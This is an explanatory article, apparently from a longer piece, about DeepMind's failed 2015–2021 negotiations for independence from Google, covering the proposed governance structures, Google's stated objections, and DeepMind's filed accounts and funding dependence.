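# Why Google refused to let DeepMind become independent

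## What DeepMind asked for and how the talks ended

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Google bought the company in January 2014. From late 2015 to April 2021, the founders negotiated for a legal structure that would keep AGI, if they ever built it, out of any one company's sole control. The talks were code-named Project Mario inside DeepMind. Google ended them without granting the structure. In April 2023, it merged the laboratory with its other AI research group, Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an effort not to fall behind in the AI race.

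Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, ran DeepMind throughout the talks. He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Legg, a New Zealander whom Hassabis met at University College London, was an early proponent of AGI when it was still a fringe idea. Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, led DeepMind Applied, the division that applied the company's research to areas such as health care and energy saving.

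Google's side was Larry Page, Sundar Pichai and David Drummond, the company's top lawyer. Page co-founded Google and was its chief executive when it bought DeepMind. In 2015 Pichai succeeded him, and Page began running Alphabet, a new parent company. Alphabet owns Google and a set of semi-independent businesses outside it, which people at the company call "bets".

Neither side has published its drafts, so most of what outsiders know comes from three journalists. Hal Hodson interviewed 25 people, most of whom spoke anonymously, for a 2019 article in *1843* magazine. Hassabis declined his interview requests. Parmy Olson first reported that the talks had failed in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021, and retold the story in her book *Supremacy* (2024). Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according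 to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Mallaby had far better access to Hassabis than Hodson did, but his book probably also relies heavily on Hassabis's own version of events.

### The sale and the safety agreement

The journalists Hodson and Olson disagree about how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. Hodson wrote in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had plenty of cash and a rough business plan in which games would pay for research. Olson said on the podcast Keen On America that large technology companies were offering DeepMind's scientists two or three times their salaries, and that Hassabis concluded he would need a big company's money to reach AGI. The sale gave DeepMind access to Google's cash flow and computing power. Olson puts the price at $650 million and Hodson at $600 million.

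The founders cared about more than money and had already turned down a larger offer. Facebook had offered $800 million, Olson said on the podcast, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would not accept an ethics board with legal control over AGI. Google accepted one. According to *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of *Supremacy* (Olson, 2025), Hassabis required that Google never use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that its leaders sign a contract placing any future AGI under an ethics board. The negotiations took months. Olson writes that Page understood such a board would make it harder for Google to profit from AGI, but agreed anyway.

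Hodson was the first to report the contract's name, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Senior London barristers drafted it, and the two companies signed it in the year before the sale closed. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's "core AGI technology", whenever that might be developed. One of Hodson's sources, who was familiar with the transaction, considered the agreement solid legal backing for DeepMind. Another told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer his detailed questions about it.

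As Hodson describes it, the agreement applied only to AGI, which did not exist. Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, and nothing in his account suggests that the Ethics Board had a say over the laboratory's budget or the products Google might make from its research. A founder who worried about who would control AI before AGI existed had reason to want more than this agreement provided.

### The board meeting of August 2015

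The safety board first met in August 2015 at the California headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. According to Olson, DeepMind's three founders attended, and Page, Pichai and general counsel Kent Walker represented Google. She also lists four outsiders: Musk, an early investor in DeepMind; Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn; Peter Dayan, the neuroscientist who had supervised Hassabis's postdoctoral research; and Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher.

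The meeting went smoothly, but soon afterwards Google told the founders that it no longer wanted the board. It said that some members had conflicts of interest, especially Musk, because he planned to support AI projects unrelated to DeepMind. It also said that setting up the board was legally impossible. Some of the people appointed to the board found these arguments absurd and suspected that Google simply did not want to give up a profitable technology.

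Google had a point about Musk. According to Olson's chronology, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk in May 2015 that someone other than Google should build AGI first. About a month later Altman proposed a laboratory under a nonprofit, and Musk agreed to everything. So Musk was already planning a competitor by the time he hosted DeepMind's safety board. The competitor, OpenAI, was announced in December 2015 with pledges of money from several backers, including Musk and Hoffman. The legal objection is harder to believe, because Google had signed a contract providing for such a board.

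It is not clear what happened to the contract. Hodson wrote in 2019 as though the Ethics Board existed and had real power, but Olson said on Keen On America that the board "never actually happened". Both accounts could be true if the agreement stayed formally in force but the board did not meet. Hodson's sources may have known more about the agreement than about what happened in practice. The founders therefore entered the later talks with a written promise about AGI that Google had declined to carry out. Hassabis and Suleyman complained angrily to Google's leadership. Legg later told Olson that the founders wanted some control, and enough independence to act if very powerful AGI seemed near.

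### Three designs for a separate DeepMind

Google responded by offering DeepMind a different kind of protection, as one of the Alphabet companies. Google's executives told the founders that these companies would run autonomously, each with its own budget, accounts and board, and perhaps outside investors. Olson writes that the founders spent a year and a half discussing with Page and others what such independence would mean. Her dates don't quite fit together, because she puts the board meeting about a year after the sale and the year and a half of discussion before Google announced Alphabet in August 2015, only nineteen months after the sale. The timeline makes more sense if most of the discussion took place after the announcement, in late 2015 and 2016.

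The central feature of the founders' design for this Alphabet company was a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents, known as the 3-3-3 board. Alphabet would still own and fund the company. But either side would need the votes of at least two independents to overrule the other, so it would matter a great deal who chose them. Other units, including the life-sciences business Verily and the self-driving car company Waymo, did leave Google for Alphabet in these years, but DeepMind did not.

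From late 2016 the founders worked on a plan to leave Google entirely, using a company limited by guarantee, a UK legal form common among nonprofits. Such a company has members instead of the shareholders who own an ordinary company, vote on its directors and collect dividends. The members normally choose the directors, and each promises to pay a small sum towards the company's debts if it closes. Because there are no shares, nobody can take the company over by buying them. But it also can't raise money by offering investors a share of later profits, so it has to rely on gifts, loans or payment for work.

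The founders therefore needed a backer who did not expect a stake. They turned to Hoffman, who pledged $1 billion, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book. They also needed Google's consent to turn DeepMind into a nonprofit, or to give it any other legal form, because Google was its sole shareholder. Without that consent, presumably the most they could do was resign, start again and hope that their colleagues followed. That threat had some force. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and he judged that their loyalty gave Hassabis considerable power over Google.

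In 2017 and 2018 Google and DeepMind turned to a compromise that would split DeepMind in two. The research side would become a separate company, and DeepMind Applied, the part whose work Google could most easily use, would stay inside Google. The founders would give up direct control of the products but keep direct control of the research that might lead to AGI.

The founders also coined a name for the organisation they wanted, a "global interest company". A charter would bind it to the public interest, and it would pay no dividends. On Keen On America, Olson called it a "general interest corporation" and said its board was to include very senior former politicians. The founders approached people such as Al Gore and Barack Obama. They flew the entire staff to Scotland for a retreat and announced there that DeepMind would become a separate organisation. Google agreed to fund the new body for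 ten years in a signed term sheet, a document that sets out the main points of a deal before the binding contract is written. Olson gave no date for the retreat or the term sheet, but they probably date from 2017 and 2018, when the two sides came closest to a settlement. They reached an agreement in 2018, but it then collapsed.

Accounts differ on how far outside Google this organisation would have stood. In *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, her own summary of the book, Olson writes that Google agreed to let DeepMind spin out into something like a non-governmental organisation, and she doesn't mention a division that stays behind. But Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, lists both a partial spin-out and a nonprofit-type legal structure among the options in Olson's *Journal* story. The founders seem to have been considering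 several versions at once, so the periods in the table below are best read as showing which design led at the time.

| Period | Design | Who would own it | Who would fund it | Who would direct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Alphabet company with a 3-3-3 board | Alphabet | Alphabet, perhaps with outside investors | Nine people: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet, three independent |
| From late 2016 | Company limited by guarantee, outside Google | Nobody, as it has no shareholders | Outside backers, with Hoffman the known one | Directors whom the company's members choose |
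| 2017–18 | Research company, with the applied arm left in Google | Google would keep the applied arm; the research company would be separate and, as a global interest company, pay no dividends | Google, under a ten-year commitment in Olson's account | For research, its own board with prominent outsiders; for the applied arm, Google |

Under two of these designs, Google would have kept funding DeepMind, but the founders were asking it to give up some control over the company. Only the walk-away plan would not have used Google's money.

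### From 2019 to the announcement of April 2021

Very little is public about what either side proposed after 2018. Axios, citing Mallaby's biography, reports that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to get Google to let DeepMind go. If that work began in late 2015 or 2016, it ended around the time the 2018 agreement failed or shortly after, roughly two years before the talks officially ended.

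When Hodson's article appeared in 2019, the founders were nearing the date when they could leave with their full payment from the sale, and a source close to DeepMind suggested to him that Alphabet had pushed that date back by two years. By the end of 2019, Suleyman had moved from DeepMind to a job at Google. Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, and Pichai took on that post while keeping his own. Drummond left in January 2020. Of the six people introduced at the start, only Hassabis and Legg remained on DeepMind's side and Pichai on Google's.

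Olson said on Keen On America that Google's executives told Hassabis at some point during the Covid pandemic that they would not let DeepMind spin out and would tie it more closely to Google. She did not know which executive told him but assumed it was Pichai. By her account, Hassabis then told the whole staff at a meeting that the negotiations were over, and most of them were very disappointed.

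In that interview Olson could not recall whether the meeting took place in April 2020 or April 2021, but her reporting at the time shows that it was late April 2021. Her *Journal* story came out in May 2021, and The Verge's summary of it, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, repeats her statement that DeepMind had told its staff "late last month". Google may have made the decision weeks or many months before the announcement.

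According to the same summary, Google set up the Advanced Technology Review Council instead of adopting the founders' designs. The council would oversee DeepMind's future work, and senior Google executives held most of its seats, whereas Alphabet would have had a third of the votes under the 3-3-3 plan.

DeepMind did not dispute that talks had taken place. Its spokesperson told The Verge that over the years it had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group" to support its long-term research, and that it kept its operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. That statement is consistent with the plan for an Alphabet company but leaves out the company limited by guarantee, which would have taken the founders out of the Alphabet group.

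## What insiders say Google objected to

Pichai does not appear to have publicly explained why Google turned DeepMind down. Google's spokespeople talk instead about the autonomy DeepMind still has. According to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), one said in August 2026 that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai.

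Most of what the public knows about Google's reasons therefore comes from people who argued with its executives. The fullest account is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, excerpted in the magazine *Colossus*. Mallaby drew on long conversations with Hassabis, DeepMind documents and interviews with advisers he does not name. The Council on Foreign Relations, where he is a senior fellow, says he also interviewed Hassabis's rivals, mentors, business partners and "estranged cofounder", evidently Suleyman. Much less of the evidence comes from Google's side. The documents and advisers are fairly good evidence of what Pichai told DeepMind in a given month, but weaker evidence of why he said it, since an executive refusing a request may give the reason that causes least offence.

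### AI and Google's core business

In November 2016, according to Mallaby, Pichai told DeepMind that Alphabet companies were for projects unrelated to Google's core business. AI did not qualify, because it mattered to search and to Google's cloud-computing business. His description of Alphabet was fair, since self-driving cars and life sciences have little to do with web search. His point about AI also matched Google's public statements. Its executives had said repeatedly that the company's future lay in AI, as The Verge pointed out in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

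But Google had offered DeepMind this status after it dropped the safety board, and AI had mattered to search then too. Perhaps Google's view changed after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, which made AI look much more valuable. Or perhaps the executives who made the offer never had Pichai's agreement.

The objection also doesn't quite justify a refusal, because Alphabet would still have owned DeepMind and could have required it to license its research to Google. But Pichai would have lost the power to set the laboratory's priorities himself. If he thought AI would soon determine how well Google's main products worked, that loss would have been serious, and a licence would not have made up for it.

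### The scientific bench

In January 2017 Pichai gave another reason, saying he would not let Google's pool of scientists be depleted. By then DeepMind's founders were working on their plan to leave Google altogether. DeepMind and Google Brain were Google's two main groups of AI researchers. If DeepMind had become an independent company, Google could easily have lost most of DeepMind's staff for good, because they were loyal to Hassabis.

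This worry is a much stronger argument against a full exit than against making DeepMind an Alphabet company, because the scientists would still have worked for Google's parent. Keeping a laboratory also doesn't guarantee keeping its scientists. John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who worked on the protein-structure program AlphaFold, recently left for Anthropic, a rival laboratory, Fortune reports. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, is leaving with several colleagues to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios. These departures came more than five years after the talks ended, in a very different market, so they can't show that Pichai was wrong in 2017.

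### Distrust of outside directors

Google's leaders also expected independent directors to pursue their own interests. The founders' design depended on these directors, because on a 3-3-3 board they would have settled any dispute between DeepMind and Alphabet.

Google had already seen Musk sit on the safety board while planning a competitor, and Hoffman back both that competitor and the founders' plan to leave Google. Hoffman may have acted out of sincere concern about who would control AGI, but that hardly mattered to Google, because he wasn't putting Alphabet's interests first in either case.

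Mallaby illustrates the distrust with a different story, about a panel that reviewed DeepMind's work in health care. DeepMind Health was part of Suleyman's applied division. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to patients at risk of acute kidney injury. When DeepMind launched the unit in February 2016, it also set up the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel and gave it unusual freedom. According to the panel's annual report (2018), the nine reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreements and could commission outside experts at DeepMind's expense. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year.

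In 2017, the UK's privacy regulator found that a hospital working with DeepMind had illegally transferred millions of patient records to the company, according to BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). In June 2018, the panel reviewing DeepMind Health examined its business model and its ties to Alphabet. The reviewers wanted to know where the unit's money would come from. They wrote that it might earn its profits abroad, or that its purpose might be to build Alphabet's brand or attract customers to Google's cloud storage.

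The panel also noticed that DeepMind Health's breast-screening project was going to use a Google cloud service, although its website promised that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The reviewers saw nothing sinister in this, since many large companies chose Google's cloud for its security, but they asked DeepMind Health to explain what the promise meant.

Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Page, objected to the report, Mallaby writes. The sentence Mallaby quotes from it sounds harsher alone than in context. It comes from a passage about public opinion, in which the panel wrote that people had turned against the technology giants and now saw them as monopolies that did not play their fair part in society. The panel gave this as a reason for DeepMind Health to publish its business model. The panel itself wrote that it did not believe DeepMind Health had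 a hidden agenda, and that it had seen no plan to sell patient data or use it for advertising. It also praised the unit's work with patients and said that the unit set a high standard in making Streams easy to use correctly.

Google had better reason to worry about another part of the report. The panel asked what would happen if Alphabet instructed DeepMind Health to break its promises, and urged the unit to entrench its separation from Alphabet "more robustly". The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, told BloombergQuint that Suleyman had offered assurances of independence from Alphabet and Google. The panel wanted commitments that would survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. That same year, DeepMind's founders were privately seeking similar commitments for the whole company. A Google executive could well have concluded that outsiders appointed by DeepMind would take DeepMind's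 side.

But DeepMind had appointed the reviewers to criticise it, and patients would have had little reason to trust reviewers who never embarrassed anyone. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote that the company had picked people "who could be angry and critical" because criticism made it better. Dominic King, who helped run the unit, also welcomed the panel's "robust challenges" when he responded to the report that upset Brin, in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). Nicola Perrin, the head of Understanding Patient Data, a group concerned with the use of health records, told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that setting up the panel showed DeepMind's openness to scrutiny.

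The health panel's behaviour is also weak evidence of how independent directors would have acted on DeepMind's board. The panel owed Alphabet nothing and could only publish advice, whereas directors of a British company have a legal duty to promote its success and avoid conflicts of interest. Those duties might not have reassured Google, though. If a charter had bound DeepMind to the public interest, its directors would have owed their loyalty to that purpose, even where it cost Alphabet money.

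The technology site Techzine, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the panel's members quarrelled with DeepMind over their access to information about research and products, how binding their recommendations were, and how independent DeepMind was from Google. Google disbanded the panel after taking over the health team, and a DeepMind spokesman said the panel was unlikely to be the right structure for the future. The reviewers' last task was to write up the lessons they had learned, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

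Google's own attempt to bring in outsiders went even worse. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, who had attended the safety board meeting in 2015, announced an external advisory council on AI ethics. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss matters such as military uses of AI and its value to authoritarian governments (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). Several of the appointments caused an outcry. One member withdrew, saying that the council was not the right place for him to work on AI ethics (Becker's Hospital Review, *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*). On 4 April Google added a note to the original announcement, saying that the council could not work as intended and that Google was ending it (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*).

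The council is poor support for the objection by Google's executives, though it may have left them even warier of outsiders. Google chose the members itself, and the council collapsed before any of them could pursue an agenda. It also came too late to explain Pichai's position in 2016 and 2017 or the failed agreement of 2018.

### Page and Pichai

Google's leaders did not all agree. Mallaby reports that Page favoured a spin-out, partly because moving loss-making units out of Google would make Google look more profitable, since Alphabet publishes Google's results separately from those of its other businesses. But Page deferred to Pichai.

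Reviewers of Mallaby's book also describe a difference in outlook. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, calls Pichai more commercially minded than his predecessor. The LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* mentions tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017, and says that Google's founders saw the future of AI more clearly than Pichai did. If Page saw AI's importance more clearly, it seems odd that he was more willing than Pichai to let DeepMind go. Their positions may partly explain this. Page ran Alphabet at the time and Pichai ran Google, so making DeepMind an Alphabet company would have moved it from Pichai's part of the business to Page's.

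Page probably could have pushed harder, since he and Brin together held a majority of Alphabet's votes. But Brin was unhappy with the one group of outside overseers that DeepMind had set up, and overruling Pichai, Google's chief executive, on the technology he considered central to the company would have been drastic. After Pichai also became Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, DeepMind's founders could no longer appeal to a sympathetic boss above him.

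### The offer to split DeepMind and the 2018 term sheet

In 2017 Pichai offered to split DeepMind, with Google keeping the applied work and letting the research go. The offer is probably the best evidence of his priorities, because it shows what he was prepared to give up. He wanted to keep the work that could improve Google's products soonest, which is consistent with his argument that AI mattered to search and cloud. But the offer is hard to reconcile with what he had said in January about protecting Google's scientists, since most of DeepMind's scientists would presumably have left with the research company.

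The two can be reconciled. Pichai may have expected Google to keep some access to the research in return for funding it, or he may have made the offer to keep the founders talking, with little intention of carrying it out. But if the offer was sincere, he thought in 2017 that Google could do without direct control of DeepMind's long-term research.

The two sides signed a term sheet in 2018. Mallaby places the deal's failure after John Giannandrea, Google's head of search and AI, left for Apple that April. His departure could have changed Pichai's mind. Pichai had already worried about losing scientists, and letting DeepMind's researchers go would now have looked much riskier than it had in 2017. The health panel's report followed in June and gave Google's leaders a new grievance against outside overseers. The order of events doesn't prove that either one caused the deal to fail, and the account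 of Google's thinking comes mainly from DeepMind's side. Google was able to back out because the main commercial promises in a term sheet are not normally binding until the parties sign a full contract.

By the end of the talks, Google was also arguing about money. According to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, the company told DeepMind that a nonprofit-style structure made no sense given how much it had spent on the laboratory. This is hard to reconcile with the term sheet, in which Google had agreed to fund a separate DeepMind for ten years. But DeepMind's costs kept rising after that, so the argument may have been stronger in 2021 than in 2018. It does not explain the refusals of 2016 and 2017, when Pichai was talking about strategy and staff.

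### Why the founders could not simply leave

The founders could instead resign and take their colleagues with them. Hoffman's pledge would have helped pay salaries, but the law largely favored Google.

DeepMind's staff worked for Google, and their contracts contained non-compete terms, which restrict where people can work after they leave. California, where Google is based, refuses to enforce nearly all such terms, but English courts enforce them if they go no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Google would have had a very strong case against a group of researchers who left together to build a copy of their old laboratory.

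Intellectual property was an even bigger obstacle. Under English law, an employer normally owns what its employees create in the course of their work. The founders would have had to leave behind DeepMind's code, trained models and patents, and avoid using confidential information when trying to rebuild them.

The technology site 9to5Google, summarising Hodson's article, wrote that the 2014 sale included an arrangement to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. This was presumably the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which covered only AGI. Even if the arrangement covered all of DeepMind's technology, a promise that Google would not seize it did not entitle the founders to take it with them.

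The threat still gave the founders some leverage, because Google could not force anyone to keep working for it. But if they had left, they would have faced lawsuits and lost years of work, and Google's lawyers surely knew that.

### The board that replaced the founders' plans

Hassabis gave the staff the news by video call, according to Singh. The Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board, would oversee DeepMind's work from then on. Its name resembled that of the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of outsiders that Google had disbanded two years earlier. But Google executives reportedly held most of the seats on the new council, so they could presumably make decisions without the other members' votes.

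## What DeepMind's company filings show about money and dependence

By 2021, Google was telling DeepMind that a nonprofit-style structure made no sense after all the money Google had spent on the lab. Outsiders can check part of that argument because DeepMind's main company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, must file audited accounts every year at Companies House, the UK's public company register. These accounts are more reliable than anyone's memory of the talks, but nearly all the payments in them are between companies that Alphabet owns, so a profit or loss means much less than it would for an independent business.

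### Turnover, costs and results

The table's figures for 2021 and 2022 come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), and those for 2023 and 2024 come from the July 2025 report of the same name. Most earlier figures come from press reports of the filings. The 2016 result is the loss before tax that Business Insider reported, and all other results are after tax. Costs are administration expenses, except in 2018 and 2020, where they are the difference between turnover and the result and so include some interest and tax.

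| Year | Turnover (£m) | Costs (£m) | Result (£m, after tax except in 2016) | Turnover as a share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 164 | −127 (before tax) | 25% |
| 2017 | 54 | 334 | −302 | 16% |
| 2018 | 103 | about 573 | −470 | 18% |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | −477 | 37% |
| 2020 | 826 | about 782 | +44 | 106% |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | +102 | 109% |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | +61 | 107% |
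| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | +113 | 110% |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | +174 | 119% |

News outlets have reported different losses for the same year because some quoted the pre-tax figure and others the after-tax figure. For 2019, City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses* gave a pre-tax loss of £460.9 million, while Thomson (2020), in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*, gave an after-tax loss of £476.6 million. For 2017, Business Insider reported a pre-tax loss of £281.9 million, and the after-tax loss was £302.2 million. The after-tax loss is bigger in both years because DeepMind recorded a tax charge despite losing money.

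### Why DeepMind became profitable in 2020

DeepMind's financial result improved by more than £500 million between 2019 and 2020, without any fall in its costs, because other Alphabet companies began paying it much more.

Other Alphabet companies were DeepMind's only real customers. In 2016 all of its revenue came from work for them, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. DeepMind describes its turnover from 2021 to 2024 as payment from other companies in the group for research and development. These payments covered 37% of its costs in 2019 and have exceeded its costs every year since. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* noted that DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump. An industry insider suggested to CNBC that it might be "creative accounting", since Alphabet could pay whatever it liked for internal services.

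The 2022 accounts contain a more mundane explanation. DeepMind calculates its fee by adding a margin to its expenses. Multinationals often use contracts like this because tax authorities expect companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would. DeepMind probably adopted this arrangement in 2020, when its turnover first exceeded its costs.

A company paid in this way will almost never make a loss, however much it spends, and spending more tends to make it look more profitable. When DeepMind's costs fell by £244 million in 2022, its profit fell too. So the profits since 2020 don't show that DeepMind's research earned Google anything. In the earlier loss-making years, Alphabet companies paid for part of the work through fees and DeepMind had to borrow to cover most of the rest, so those losses don't mean the research was worthless.

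Google therefore largely decided whether DeepMind made a profit or a loss. Alphabet's group accounts cancel out payments between its own companies, which leaves only what DeepMind spent on staff and outsiders. DeepMind had made a profit in 2020, the year before Google ended the talks in April 2021, so Google can't have been objecting to a current loss, though it could still have objected to the costs.

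The fee arrangement also weakens Page's financial case for a spin-out. If DeepMind had left Google but kept charging it for everything DeepMind spent, Google would have looked no more profitable than before.

### Loans and yearly promises

Before 2020, DeepMind depended heavily on loans from its owner. At the end of 2018 it had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including an £883 million loan from its owner, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. In 2019 Google waived a £1.1 billion loan, Thomson reported. The lender was Google Ireland Holdings Unlimited, one of Alphabet's investment companies, according to *DeepMind's mounting losses*.

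DeepMind's accounts still list £1,114.8 million as a "capital contribution", meaning money from its owner that it never has to repay. This is almost certainly the waived loan, because DeepMind's policy is to record debts waived by a parent company this way.

The waiver removed one possible obstacle to independence. If DeepMind had left while it still owed the money, it would have started with a debt of about $1.5 billion, more than Hoffman had pledged. But the waiver probably wasn't a step towards letting DeepMind go. Parent companies often write off loans that a subsidiary can't repay, and Google still owned all of DeepMind afterwards.

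Google LLC, the main Google company, also promises in writing every year to support DeepMind for at least another twelve months. DeepMind's directors rely on this promise when they declare that the company can pay its debts. Such promises are routine for subsidiaries and normally cover twelve months, so the short period isn't a sign that Google was reluctant to pay. But the promise is a much weaker commitment than the ten years of funding in the 2018 term sheet.

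In 2023 DeepMind paid its parent a dividend of £175 million, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024). The founders had wanted a company that would pay no dividends. Since DeepMind's income came from Alphabet, the dividend mostly returned Alphabet's own money.

### Staff and computers

DeepMind's biggest expense was its staff. Staff costs rose from £104.7 million in 2016 to £398 million in 2018. They reached £468 million in 2019, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*, which put the workforce at about 1,000. That is roughly £470,000 per person, although the total also includes costs such as travel and office equipment.

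It also includes pay in shares, which would have been a serious problem for the founders' plan to leave. A company limited by guarantee has no shares to offer in place of Alphabet stock, so the founders would have needed to find more cash or persuade their colleagues to accept less.

In its accounts for 2022, DeepMind Technologies states that its workforce "is directly employed by other Alphabet group companies", which charged it £969 million for staff and related costs in 2021. A year later DeepMind listed this reliance as a business risk, because its research would suffer if those companies failed to attract and keep good people. If Google had handed the founders DeepMind Technologies in 2021, they would have received a company with no employees of its own, unless Google also agreed to transfer the researchers' contracts.

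They would have received almost no computers either. At the end of 2021, the IT equipment that DeepMind itself owned had a book value of about £2,000. Book value falls as equipment ages, but all of this equipment had cost only £709,000 when new.

DeepMind's computing power came mainly from Google's data centres. In 2016 DeepMind incurred a "management service fee" of £41.1 million, a quarter of its costs that year, which Quartz says covered property and the running of its computer systems. By 2019 its non-staff costs were about £249 million, and computing probably accounted for much of that. *DeepMind's mounting losses* concluded that DeepMind's growth had made it more dependent on Google's money and cloud infrastructure. An independent DeepMind could have rented computers from Google or one of its competitors, but renting from Google would have kept it dependent on its former owner.

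It's hard to tell what this computing would have cost an outsider. Alphabet's companies agree the charges in the accounts among themselves, and the charges can change for reasons that have little to do with how much computing DeepMind uses. For example, DeepMind's costs other than staff fell from £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024, and DeepMind attributed the fall in its total costs to lower charges from other group companies. It seems very unlikely that the laboratory needed less than a fifth as much computing. If Google was also charging DeepMind less than the market price before 2021, independence would have cost more than the accounts suggest.

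### How the founders planned to pay

The founders had several ideas for raising money, according to Mallaby. One was for hospitals to give DeepMind a share of what its software saved them. This might eventually have worked, but only if many hospitals bought the software and agreed on how much they had saved. DeepMind lost the chance to try when Google took over the health team.

Another idea was to make money in financial markets, and DeepMind had about 20 people working on trading. Reuters reported on a trading project in November 2025. According to *The DeepMind Hedge Fund Myth*, a blog post about the Reuters story, staff nicknamed the project "DeepTick". Its models sometimes beat the market in tests, but it never became a hedge fund, and DeepMind shut it down. The blogger blames legal and reputational risks, but that explanation is the blogger's own.

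Mallaby and Reuters both describe a trading effort inside DeepMind. Mallaby presents it as a way to pay for independence, but the results Reuters reported give little reason to think it could have. Many trading strategies do well in tests and then fail with real money, partly because large trades move prices. DeepMind would have needed profits of several hundred million pounds a year, and probably a large amount of capital to trade with.

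Reuters has also reported that Hassabis worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue. His allies at Google deny that he neglected the business. But if Reuters is right, Hassabis may have been more eager to make money for an independent DeepMind than for Alphabet, which would not have reassured Pichai.

DeepMind would have needed backers for most of the money. Mallaby reports a plan to raise $5 billion from outside Google, including $1 billion from Hoffman. Under the 2018 term sheet, Google itself would have provided $15 billion over ten years.

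For comparison with these sums, DeepMind's costs in 2019 were £717 million, or roughly $975 million at about $1.36 to the pound. That rate is based on Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020), which converted £265.5 million into $360.5 million.

| Source of money | Amount | How long it would last at 2019 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | $1 billion | About 1 year |
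| All outside backers, including Hoffman | $5 billion | About 5 years |
| Google, under the term sheet | $15 billion over ten years | About 15 years |

The $5 billion in outside money would have looked more generous when the founders were planning their exit, because it would have lasted eleven years at 2017 costs. But DeepMind's costs then rose so quickly that if the fund had paid all the company's bills from January 2017, it would have run out around the end of 2021. An independent DeepMind could have grown more slowly, or raised more money after a breakthrough such as AlphaFold.

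Google's offer was much closer to what DeepMind turned out to need. It was equivalent to $1.5 billion a year, about 50% more than DeepMind cost in 2019. DeepMind's costs from 2019 to 2024 were roughly $8.5 billion at the same exchange rate, and six years of the promised funding would have been $9 billion. The comparison is rough because the term sheet may not have spread the payments evenly, and a DeepMind without its applied division would have been smaller but might have had to pay more for computing. Even so, the negotiators seem to have chosen a realistic figure.

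### Was DeepMind too expensive to free?

Google could afford to fund an independent DeepMind. Alphabet made a net profit of $34.3 billion in 2019, and DeepMind's costs that year were less than 3% of that profit. Google also kept spending after it ended the talks. DeepMind's costs rose by about 60% in 2021, to £1.25 billion, or $1.7 billion at the same exchange rate. That is more than the term sheet would have cost Google in an average year.

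A better version of Google's argument is that it had paid too much for DeepMind to give it away. Google bought the company for around £400 million, and DeepMind's costs from 2016 to 2020 added up to nearly £2.6 billion. If this leading AI laboratory had become a company without shares, Google would have had no claim on its future profits and no stake to sell.

The people and technology Google had paid for were still valuable, so it was reasonable for Google to want something in return for them, even though keeping DeepMind could not recover the money already spent. A licence to use DeepMind's research might have been enough, depending on how much Pichai cared about setting the laboratory's priorities, which the accounts don't show.

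The costs were a bigger problem for the founders than for Google. Each year DeepMind needed more money, and fewer people could provide it without asking for a stake. In 2016 a single billionaire could have paid for the laboratory for several years, but by 2021 Hoffman's whole pledge would have lasted about seven months.

### The companies formed in August 2019

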